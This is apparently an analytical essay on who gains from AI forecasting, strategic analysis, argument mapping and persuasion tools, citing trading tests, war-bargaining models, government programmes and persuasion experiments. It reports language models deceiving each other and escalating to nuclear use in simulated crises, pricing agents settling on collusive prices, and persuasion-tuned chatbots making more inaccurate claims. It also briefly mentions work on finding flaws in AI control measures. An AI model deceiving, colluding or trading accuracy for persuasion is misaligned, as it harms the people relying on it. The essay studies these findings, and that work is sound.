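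*Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe* (Cameron D., 2026) argues that capabilities researchers haven't necessarily thought of everything safety researchers might say, though safety researchers sometimes assume they have. Complex questions connected to many other fields offer many plausible lines of thought, so an outsider may try one that the experts haven't. One example is prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses, which changed economics. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a similar point about markets, which approach efficiency only when well-informed people compete hard.

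The opportunity-cost argument is therefore a good defence of datasets about philosophy but a poor defence of new training techniques. It also doesn't apply to dangerous skills that companies aren't trying to teach. Few others are working on these skills, so a small team could advance them a lot. The researcher was much more worried about such skills, for example finding flaws in the measures that keep an AI system under control, than about faster AI research.

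### Time that extra researchers can't replace

A project can help safety research more than it helps AI research and still do harm. Some safety studies have to happen in order because each needs the results of the one before. Suppose a chain of such studies takes 30 months no matter how many people work on it, and dangerous AI will arrive in month 31. If a project halves the work needed for all other safety research but makes dangerous AI arrive in month 29, the chain won't be finished in time.

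The critic was particularly concerned about work that needs calendar time, such as campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for new research and building technology to verify how much computing power others are using. Another commenter objected that AI systems good at safety research would supply much more labour before the deadline. They might also shorten the chain of studies, if its steps are mostly thinking. Politics is harder to speed up, and the critic doubted that campaigners would find it much easier to get bills through Congress if they had AI systems from six months in the future.

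In the discussion, the critic conceded that a careful team might make an AI system fairly good at AI strategy without making it much better at AI research, but thought this would create new kinds of dual use. For example, an AI system skilled at lobbying for a pause could also lobby against one. The critic expected AI laboratories to have the advantage because they have the most computing power and might keep their best models to themselves.

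## Who gains when forecasting and strategic analysis become cheap?

The worry that AI laboratories will keep their best models to themselves is part of the empowerment argument, which assumes that narrow groups will gain more from epistemic AI than the people they want to outmanoeuvre. Whether they do depends partly on what they use it for. A trader profits from knowing something other traders don't, so a forecast loses its value to her once everyone has it. But two governments that want to avoid a war can both do better if they have the same forecast.

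### A trade and a border dispute

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a housing bill passes and nothing if it fails. It costs 60 cents, but a hedge fund's forecaster correctly puts the chance of passage at 70%. The fund buys 10,000 contracts and can expect to make 10 cents on each, or $1,000. The sellers can expect to lose the same $1,000, and the exchange's fees leave the two sides slightly worse off overall. If the sellers had used the same forecaster, they would have asked for 70 cents and the fund would have had nothing to gain.

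Trading can still help people who never trade. The fund's purchases push the price towards 70 cents, and a builder deciding whether to buy land can look up that price for free.

War is different because fighting destroys things that both sides value. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that some peaceful settlement should therefore leave both sides better off, and that they may fail to reach it because they disagree about who would win. Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 100. The winner of a war would take all of it, and each side would lose 15 in the fighting. If A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, it expects 70 − 15 = 55 from a war and won't settle for less. If B thinks A has a 30% chance, B also expects 55 from a war, so it won't give up more than 45.

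| A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Least A accepts | Most B gives up | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 55 | 45 | None |
| 50% | 50% | 35 | 65 | A gets 35 to 65 |
| 50% | 30% | 35 | 45 | A gets 35 to 45 |

Suppose A's true chance of winning is 50%. A war is then worth 35 to each side on average and an even split is worth 50, so a forecast that both sides believe is worth 15 to each. If only A has the forecast, the two can still make a deal, but B gets a larger share because it still overestimates its strength and demands more.

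The forecast helps less if A learns from it that A is stronger than B thinks. If A's true chance of winning is 70% and only A knows this, the two countries are back in the situation shown in the first row. A can tell B, but B knows that A would say so whether or not it was true, and proving it might reveal the weakness that A plans to exploit.

### What AI traders have earned

The founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi was claiming to have multiplied his money about 57,000 times. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing that. If a million people tried, up to about 17 might succeed, but few of them would run a forecasting company. So luck is a poor explanation if the story is complete. An audit would show whether he left anything out, such as money he added along the way or losses in other accounts.

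In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander also repeats a second founder's claim to be beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, one built so that market-wide rises and falls cancel out. Luck could much more easily explain this result. If the yearly returns of such a portfolio typically vary by 15 percentage points, about one unskilled fund in twenty would do as well in a given year.

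Alexander believed both founders. Warren Hatch, replying for Good Judgment in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, said the excitement was well ahead of anything anyone had measured. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so Hatch has a financial interest too. The AI from Preseen, the first founder's company, came third in an outside test, the spring Metaculus Cup. That is good evidence that it forecasts well, but it doesn't confirm the $2 million.

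*AIA Forecaster*, by Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), describes a system built by their employer, the hedge fund Bridgewater. Ten agents separately research and forecast each question. A supervising agent looks for points where they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. A formula then moves the answer further from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

The system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but it was less accurate than the market price on prediction markets in which many people trade. On 1,610 questions from such markets, its Brier score was 0.126, while the price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two forecasts scored 0.106. The system had about a third of the weight, so if the price was 60% and the system gave 80%, the combined forecast would be about 67%. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market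 can still be worth paying for, as long as its forecasts reflect information that the price leaves out.

A better Brier score doesn't guarantee a profit, though. The comparison ignores trading costs, and Bridgewater ran it on events that had already happened. In a smaller test on open markets, the forecaster scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but only 64 of those markets closed in time, too few to show which was more accurate. Bridgewater published the design but withheld the names of the two search services it compared, one of which produced clearly better forecasts, so rivals can copy the design more easily than the results.

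#### When the losers report too

Founders who lose money have little reason to tell a blogger about it, so tests that report every trader's result are more informative, even when the people who ran the platform also wrote the report. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each and let them trade on their own. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two fleets of agents that their own company ran for customers. The first traded memecoins, cryptocurrencies with little value beyond their popularity, and the second used borrowed money to bet on the prices of about 100 assets.

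| Test | Length | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models on Kalshi | 57 days | Real | All lost, by 16% to 31% |
| The same models on Polymarket | 4 weeks | Real | Average loss of 1.1% |
| Memecoin fleet | 21 days | Real | 16% of accounts made a profit |
| Second fleet | 69 days | Mostly simulated | 15% of active agents were ahead over the last week, against 53% of ordinary traders |

The ordinary traders in the last row came from the exchange's leaderboard, so they may have been better than average. The six models had little scaffolding and are now several generations old, so their losses don't disprove a specialised company's 2026 claims about its own system. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes live tests in which some AI agents did make money, but one agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22% depending on the model it used.

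Barton's team found that poor forecasts were only part of the problem. Users set how much risk their agents took, and the agents hardly adjusted it to conditions. They typically borrowed enough to multiply their bets by five whether an asset's price was stable or volatile, and the exchange forcibly closed 4.3% of positions in the most volatile assets but only 0.7% in the least volatile. Deciding how much to stake is part of strategic competence, the skill of judging what to do over long horizons when other actors respond. Cheap forecasts won't help a user much if the agent acting on them lacks that skill.

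Advice also doesn't help when everyone gets it at once. The memecoin agents all used the same model, and 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour on 1 March. The last to buy paid more because the first had already pushed up the price.

The same problem limits what anyone can learn from tests on old data. Stanford's business school describes an AI stock-picker that used only public information and was tested on improving the past portfolios of about 3,300 mutual funds. The test couldn't include how the other funds would have responded. If they had all had the stock-picker at the time, share prices would already have reflected its advice.

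#### Who wins on prediction markets now

Professionals already take most of the profits in prediction markets, with or without AI. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) found that the most sophisticated traders captured the vast majority of gains on Kalshi. On Polymarket, the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on November's midterm elections, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*. A cheap AI forecaster could narrow this gap by giving ordinary users better probability estimates, but professionals can buy it too and are better at turning a forecast into a trade.

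Some profits come from secret information rather than analysis. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports that 52% of long-shot bets on military markets won, counting bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less. If the prices had been right, no more than about 35% would have won. Someone who paid 35 cents every time would have made about 49% before fees. Skilled forecasters might account for some of this, but they would have to be far better at predicting military action than the AI forecasters are at predicting anything in a busy market.

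Professional traders and automated accounts appear to copy these bets, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. The copying moves the price further and can warn anyone watching that an attack is coming. The price movement in the housing example gave a builder useful information for free, but here it helps the opposing army. The trader profits, while the soldiers lose the element of surprise and face more danger.

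In November, Alexander estimated that general models were only about six months behind specialised forecasters, so a trader's lead from better software alone may be short. This somewhat eases the worry about epistemic power concentration, in which whoever has the best tools for understanding the world holds a lasting advantage, but it is less reassuring where six months is long enough to do something permanent.

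### Governments

Governments are interested in using AI for strategic analysis and planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a programme to use AI agents for military planning and war-gaming, starting with the American commands responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 includes projects on AI-assisted simulation and on agents that support decisions from campaign planning to strikes. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven system in 2025 to combine intelligence and plan operations.

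China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a DeepSeek model to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. That speed would matter much more if the assessments were also right, but few governments publish evidence that such assessments are accurate.

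#### A grammar checker for reasoning

The clearest official example of epistemic AI is REASON, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. An analyst writes a draft, and REASON's software suggests evidence she has missed, including evidence against her view, and points out weak reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* compares the software to a grammar checker and says it won't write the report.

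IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites Curveball, the informant who invented nearly everything American intelligence thought it knew about Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories. Better reasoning about him could have benefited both the United States and Iraq, much like the shared forecast in the border dispute. But a presidential commission found that analysts had discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and that nobody had passed the evidence of his fabrications on to policymakers. REASON might have helped analysts weigh the contrary evidence, but it would not have gotten the evidence of fabrication to policymakers.

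IARPA planned nearly four years of development, with a separate team testing whether the tool produced better reports, and said there was no guarantee of success. It has publicly described the programme's aims but not its results. The idea is still sensible, because analysts are supposed to test each conclusion against rival explanations. The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes this as slow, laborious work that AI makes more achievable.

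Current models may not be ready for all intelligence work. *Testing Time*, from NSPDI at the University of Virginia, assessed 13 models on describing how data change over time, a common task in the field. Their judgements often became more convoluted and less reliable when they had longer to reason. In the Metaculus tests, by contrast, every model forecast better with more reasoning, so good forecasting scores may not carry over to an agency's own work. The models in *Testing Time* also struggled to express uncertainty or explain how they had reached a conclusion, and an analyst needs both to check their work.

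#### Models in simulated crises

Experiments with simulated crises give more cause for concern. In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models tried to deceive each other and reasoned in detail about what the other side believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game, and no model ever gave in. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

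These models were playing leaders in a game with no real casualties. A model advising a cautious president might behave quite differently, and so might the president. But war-gamers use models to play the enemy as well as to give advice, and in that role it matters more whether the models behave like people. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. A government that trusted such a simulation might overestimate the danger of an attack and mobilise first.

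Strategic advice also depends on which model gives it. In 2025 researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies tested several models on hundreds of foreign-policy scenarios. Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are now old, but the finding suggests that a ministry should put the same crisis to several models before relying on advice from any of them.

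### Voters, customers and rivals

Campaigns and companies want to predict how people will respond without asking them. Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each in 2024 and built an AI agent from each transcript. The agents reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Agents that knew only basic demographic facts reached about 71%. Campaigns can buy demographic data on millions of voters but can't interview each of them for two hours.

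Simulated customers did worse in a 2025 project led by researchers at Columbia Business School. They built a digital twin of each participant from a long questionnaire and compared people with their twins in 19 new studies. The average correlation was only about 0.2, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the variation between people. The twins also varied less than the people did. Predicting how people will react to a new product or scandal is harder than what Park's agents did, which was mostly to answer questions similar to those covered in the interviews.

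A campaign may not need to predict individual voters correctly if the errors cancel out across a district, which they don't always do. The company Aaru used simulated voters to predict a 2024 New York congressional primary very closely, but its simulation of that year's presidential election favoured Kamala Harris, who lost. One miss in a close race is weak evidence about a method, and conventional polls missed too. Still, it suggests that simulated voters reflect some of the gaps in the data behind them.

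Simulating voters can benefit both the voters and whoever runs the simulation. A party that learns that tenants want insulation more than cash can change its policy, and a health ministry can find out why people are skipping a vaccine. But the party can use the same simulation to find out which voters would stay home if discouraged.

Two rival companies that get better at predicting each other's moves can both gain at their customers' expense. Two petrol stations on the same road might each cut prices if they thought the other would be slow to respond. If both can predict that the other will match any cut within the hour, neither has a reason to start. Like A and B in the border dispute, they avoid a costly fight, but drivers pay more as a result. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found something like this in 2024, when pricing agents built on language models settled on prices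 above the competitive level without being told to collude.

### Would a temporary lead make conflict more likely?

Gooen expected better forecasting to reduce conflict. He argued that more capable organisations coordinate better and cited the long decline in violence as evidence, though he granted that the risk of war between great powers might be an exception. He also saw no reason to think that better epistemic tools would change the balance of power in ways anyone could yet predict.

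The border dispute supports the first claim when both sides come to believe the same accurate forecast. The second claim is true, but a change that doesn't predictably favour either rival can still be very dangerous, as it would be if a coin toss decided which of them got a decisive advantage.

A temporary lead is the hardest case for Gooen. Suppose a better planning system raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, both sides know it, and B will have the same system next year. A war now is worth 55 to A. B would give up more than that today, but nothing stops B from demanding a new deal next year. A's chance of winning will then be back to 50%, and A can expect to keep only about half the territory. Most of the territory's value lies in later years, so A does better by fighting now than by accepting a promise that B won't keep. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Better forecasts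 can make it worse, because A can then know exactly how long its lead will last.

In this example, A fights only if its lead adds more than 15 percentage points to its chance of winning, because the war itself would harm A as much as a 15-point drop in that chance. A nuclear war would do the attacker vastly more harm, so a somewhat better forecaster wouldn't tempt a sane government to start one, although a system that could locate every enemy submarine might. Cyberattacks, sabotage and trade restrictions harm the attacker much less, so a small lead could be enough to make them worthwhile.

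B would be safer if it got the planning system at the same time as A, but A has no reason to share it. An outside developer could release it to both at once, but selling it first to the highest bidder would create the kind of temporary lead that makes A want to fight.

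## Do AI reasoning tools narrow or widen the gap between elites and the public?

If everyone gets a tool at once, nobody has the temporary lead that tempts country A to fight, but a ministry and a tenants' association still differ in what they can do with the tool. Governments, large companies and rich people can have better access to the best models, more money for computation, more skill in using the tools, and more power to act on the answers. A tool can narrow one of these gaps and still widen the gap in how much people benefit from it.

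Suppose a new rent law affects a property company and a tenants' association. Each side's benefit is its understanding of the law, scored out of 100, times the share of what it learns that it can act on. In this example, with invented numbers, the company can act on 60% by rewriting its leases, and the tenants can act on 10% by complaining and voting. Then both get the same AI research assistant.

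| | Understanding before | Understanding after | Benefit before | Benefit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 70 | 90 | 42 | 54 |
| Tenants | 20 | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Gap | 50 | 10 | 40 | 46 |

The tenants now understand the law almost as well as the company does, but the gap in benefit has grown. An advocate could fairly reply that the tenants' benefit has quadrupled while the company's has risen by less than a third.

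### Who gains from the same tool

Several experiments have given people of different skill the same AI help. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December 2023. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group had a weaker model that was instructed not to forecast. GPT-4 Turbo cut people's errors by 24 to 28%, and the more skilled forecasters gained as much as the others. But the experiment could easily have missed a real difference, because the team judged skill from a few short questions, and the people it classed as more skilled were barely more accurate on the main questions even in the control group.

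Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got a business adviser built on GPT-4. The published version reports no detectable effect on average revenues or profits. Entrepreneurs who had been doing badly did worse with the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained. The two groups differed in which advice they followed, but didn't seem to differ in what they asked or what advice they got.

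Both experiments used models from 2023. Trials with newer models have also produced mixed results. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina several sources of information and an email from an imaginary boss, and asked them to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution. Some had an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

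Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used a Gemini tutor in about half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Ghahramani announced the results on behalf of Google DeepMind in June, in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026).

The table gives some effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are. A gain of one SD would move an average person above about 84% of the group.

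| Trial | People | Effect on weaker starters | Effect on stronger starters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 991 | Errors 24–28% lower | About the same |
| Otis and colleagues | 640 | Nearly 10% worse | Perhaps over 15% better |
| Cruces and colleagues | 1,174 | +1.24 SD | +0.83 SD |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 | About +0.06 SD | About +0.45 SD |

In Argentina, the weaker starters were people with less education, and the assistant closed three quarters of the gap between them and the more educated, from 0.548 to 0.139 SD. The Sierra Leone figures are for pupils who started one SD below and one SD above the average, and are calculated from an average gain of 0.258 SD that rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of starting skill. That average gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google was testing its own product, though an outside company wrote the maths tests. The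 report says that new educational tools often widen gaps in achievement. Its explanation for the weaker pupils' smaller gains, that motivation and poor reading and digital skills will be the main barriers, is a guess.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that less skilled people gain most from AI on well-defined tasks, while more skilled people tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. Who gains more seems to depend on how much of the job the AI can do by itself.

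An Argentine participant could have the assistant write most of the email, and heavy users did well even when they put in little effort. But the Kenyan entrepreneurs had to choose which advice to follow and carry it out, and the pupils had to learn the maths themselves. Cruces and colleagues also cite a university debating competition in which abler participants gained more from AI. If this explanation is right, unskilled users gain most from a forecaster whose answer they can copy, and skilled users gain most from strategic advice.

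People don't always copy the answer when they should. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, analysed 77 adults who forecast questions from Polymarket, some with AI and some without. The Brier scores (lower is better) were:

| Forecaster | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
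| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. Intelligence scores didn't predict who would do well with AI, but the ability to see other people's perspectives did. If that holds up, the gap in how well people use AI may not match the existing gap between elites and the public. But this was a small pilot, and Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, based on how they had worked.

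Practice may matter too. Anthropic (2026) reported that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 4 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users, after allowing for differences in task, model and country. But Claude itself judged success, and people who found it useless had probably stopped using it.

### Access and money

Microsoft (2026) estimates that 22.9% of working-age people in the Global North, its term for the richer countries, used generative AI in the first half of 2025, against 13.1% in the Global South. By the second quarter of 2026 the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, although use rose by about a quarter in both groups. Wealth doesn't fully explain differences in use, since the rate was 64.3% in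 Singapore and 33.0% in the United States.

Counting users understates the gap, because someone who tried a chatbot once counts as much as someone who uses it all day. In earlier figures from Anthropic, Claude use per working-age person was about 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, which include electricity, an internet connection and a computer. Making a model free doesn't give these people access to it. Even after allowing for income and internet access, use is also lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages offer AI developers little text to train on.

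Claude use is becoming more even across US states. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 30% of the total in August 2025 and 24% in February 2026. Regular users still differ from American workers as a whole. When Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users this spring, 23% were managers, compared with 7% of American workers, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4%. The schooling needed to understand the average prompt fell from 12.2 years in November to 11.9 in February, a faint sign of broader use across education levels. This was partly because more people were asking about topics such as sport and home maintenance.

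Little public data exists on how much free users lose by not paying. Paid Claude accounts can use every class of model, and Opus, then the most capable class, made up about half of their use in February. People also use more computation for better-paid work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, as those from the worst-paid third.

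More computation can produce better answers, as it did when Metaculus ran the same models with higher reasoning effort. OpenAI's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI in a day, enough to pay for 300 forecasts like the one Alexander bought for $8. A laboratory's staff can also use models that nobody outside can buy. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden expected frontier AI companies and governments to have a big advantage in epistemic AI for this reason.

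### When better information buys more of it

In an April 2026 article for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden described how such an advantage might last. In epistemic power concentration, whoever has the best tools uses what they learn to gain money or political power, and uses those gains to stay ahead in understanding. They expect this to get easier as AI does more of the tool-building. A rich organisation now needs good developers as well as money, but it may soon be able to turn a large computing budget directly into better tools.

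Whether a lead lasts depends on how much of it survives each round. Suppose a 10% lead in forecasting brings a group 5% more resources than its rivals, and a 10% lead in resources brings 5% better forecasts. A 20% lead in forecasting then brings 10% more resources, which bring a lead of only 5% in forecasting, so the advantage fades. If 10% brought 12% at each step instead, the 20% lead would become 28.8% after one round and keep growing. In general, if a forecasting lead of *x* brings a resource lead of *ax*, and a resource lead of *y* brings a forecasting lead of *by*, the advantage grows when

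*a* × *b* > 1

Nobody has measured *a* or *b*. *b* is smaller when rivals can copy a tool cheaply, and limits on how predictable the world is also reduce it. But the calculation leaves out gains that remain after a lead is lost. A company can keep the profits it made while it was ahead, and a government can keep a law it passed while it was ahead.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden were only somewhat worried about this. They worried more about tools that mislead people in ways nobody can detect, and about people becoming locked into trusting tools that don't deserve it.

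The most worrying case is a government that gets access first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) discusses how AI will first have a large effect. One reader replied that if this effect is better understanding, an authoritarian government might get it before the public and use it to make its power permanent. The government could ask the AI which judges to replace, which generals to promote and when to call an election, all without needing to lie to anyone, and the public might never learn that the system existed.

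Such a government would still need the power to carry out the plan, and many rulers have entrenched themselves without AI. Current systems are also much better at short-range forecasts than at long-range strategy. But an open-weight copy that is released six months later doesn't help the opposition much if the government has already replaced the electoral commission.

### The case for levelling

One argument that AI reasoning tools narrow the gap is that they make analysis cheaper. Ministries and banks have long paid staff to estimate what a budget or a treaty would do, which a local newspaper couldn't afford. Now the newspaper can buy a researched forecast for a few dollars. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best commercial ones, so a company can't keep the price of ordinary analysis high for long.

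Ming's pilot suggests that cheap models may be good enough for many questions. Two of the four models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, were open-weight versions small enough to run on a good laptop. They scored 0.071 and 0.055, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0.046 (lower is better). All four did far better than the unaided people. The questions were probably easy, since the market price scored 0.035, and the models' scores might differ more on harder ones.

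"Good enough" matters because a watchdog, unlike a trader, doesn't have to know something that others don't. To judge whether a dam will cost twice its budget, a watchdog needs an accurate answer, and it loses nothing if the ministry has a slightly better one. The public can gain a lot from this kind of work even while elites stay ahead.

Checking a plan is also often easier than devising one. An opposition party could use a model to check whether each bill would weaken the courts, with far less work than drafting the bills took. This works only for plans the party can see, and a government with a good model could hide a power grab by spreading it over twenty dull amendments. The party's model might still detect it by reading all twenty together, which few members of parliament have time to do.

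Automation could help watchdogs build tools as well as use them. Forethought notes that building a good misinformation tracker now takes editorial judgement and expertise, but that automation will make computing power the main constraint. Computing power is "more symmetrically available", so a small newsroom could build a tracker without hiring specialists. The article presents this shift as a danger, because responsible organisations tend to have more of the expertise, and a propagandist could rent the same computers.

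When analysis becomes easy to get, it helps people least if they can't act on it. In the rent example, the gap in benefit would have stayed at 40 if the tenants could have acted on 17.5% of what they learned instead of 10%. An assistant that drafted their complaints and found the deadline for an appeal might raise their share to that level. Rules on access could give them the assistant, but they would still need a tribunal that hears the appeal.

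## Can tools that map arguments be turned to persuasion?

A tenants' association that wants a better rent law needs to know why other residents oppose one. An argument mapper can set out their reasons and show which rest on weak evidence. A property company can use the same map to find the fears that would keep those residents on its side.

### How an argument mapper works

A language model first divides a text into separate arguments and labels each one, for example as a premise or a main conclusion. It then decides which arguments are connected and whether one supports or attacks the other. *Graphionale* (2026) prints instructions for the model to find every claim, rewrite it as a short statement that makes sense alone, and draw an arrow from each premise to the conclusion it supports. The model may add an unstated premise if the logic needs one, which is useful because documents often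 leave out their assumptions and the objections to them, as *GroundWork* (2026) points out.

A consideration-surfacing tool lists the arguments and facts that bear on a question. It also has to rank them, since a question such as whether to tax carbon has hundreds. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one way to weigh arguments. In its example, the Greens claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions, with an initial strength of 0.7 out of 1. Conservatives object that it raises costs for households and firms (0.6). The Greens add that the revenue can go into renewable energy (0.8). These initial strengths don't measure truth, since they reflect how plausible each argument is in the debate and come partly from the language model's confidence in its own output.

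The strength of the main claim then depends on the balance *b*, which is the strength of its supporters minus that of its attackers, here 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2:

*E* = *b*² / (1 + *b*²)

Final strength = (1 − *E*) × initial strength, plus *E* if *b* is positive

The claim's final strength is 0.712, slightly higher than at the start. Removing one argument at a time shows how much each matters. Removing the objection about costs would raise the claim's strength to 0.817, while removing the point about revenue would lower it to 0.515. The tool should list the revenue point first because it has the larger effect.

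The same formula can show what would change a particular person's mind. Suppose a voter expects politicians to waste the money and gives the revenue argument a score of only 0.1. Replacing the original score with hers lowers the claim's score from 0.712 to 0.56, and convincing her about the revenue would bring it back up to 0.712.

### Changing what the tool ranks

Suppose a tool has found four considerations about the tax. The table gives invented estimates, in points out of 100, of how far each should move a fair assessment of the policy and how far it would move this voter's support.

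| Consideration | Effect on a fair assessment | Effect on her support |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions fell in countries with similar taxes | +12 | +1 |
| Some factories will move abroad | −9 | −6 |
| The revenue will pay for wind farms | +5 | +2 |
| Most households will get back more than they pay | +4 | +8 |

A tool for understanding the policy lists them in this order, with the largest effect first, whichever way the effect goes. A campaign for the tax can use the same software to extract and link claims, but it sorts by the last column, opens with the rebate and never mentions the factories. The voter may be glad to hear about the rebate if households will get back more than they pay, but the campaign's version would rank it first even if that promise were false.

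Ranking by effect on belief isn't always manipulative. To find out how secure her opinion is, the voter might ask what would change her own mind, and she would want the factories on the list.

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, built a system that uses a graph of arguments about England's £9,000 university fees to persuade people. Such graphs usually help people work out which arguments hold up against all the objections. The researchers said they were trying to predict how people would react to arguments, not to establish which ones people ought to accept. They asked one group of people how far they believed each argument and which concerns, such as fairness or the economy, mattered most to them. The system then predicted a new person's concerns from a short personality test and some demographic questions, and simulated 1,000 continuations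 of the conversation before choosing each reply.

The gains were small. On a scale from −3 to 3, opinions changed by an average of 0.16 points among the 126 people who talked to this system and 0.14 among the 119 whose chatbot chose its counterarguments at random. Only the first change was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two systems differed in their effect. Both systems often answered every argument a person raised, which counts as a win on the argument graph, yet many of those people kept the same opinion or moved in the opposite direction to the one intended.

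Covering both sides of an argument doesn't by itself prevent a map from being used to persuade, because a persuader also benefits from knowing the other side's arguments. In *Impact of Argument Type and Concerns in Argumentation with a Chatbot*, Chalaguine, Hamilton and colleagues (2019) noted that a chatbot that encourages exercise needs information about people's reasons for not exercising. They collected arguments from both sides and found that this material could make a chatbot more persuasive.

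### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest experiments on AI persuasion used ordinary chatbots without argument maps. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

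Hackenburg's team varied the model's size, instructions and training, and the information it had about the person. One of their training methods closely resembles the one used for WebGPT, whose reward model predicted which answer people would prefer. Hackenburg's team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score.

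| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accuracy of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Different developer training of the same model, GPT-4o | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Reward model choosing the replies (open models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence | +2.3 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.6 | Higher for open models, mixed for commercial ones |
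| Personalisation | +0.4 | None given |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | 4.9 points higher |

Personalisation had little effect on persuasion, even when the model had the person's age, ideology, party and reasons for their view. Information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, mattered much more. It accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiment's conditions, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Instructing a model to use facts worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the person's morals.

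More persuasive settings were usually less accurate. The team estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. That combination made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% were inaccurate, while the average condition made fewer than six, of which 16% were inaccurate. A person would therefore encounter roughly three times as many accurate claims and seven times as many inaccurate ones. The errors seem to result from making so many claims, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Science News that someone who needs a million facts will eventually run out of good ones.

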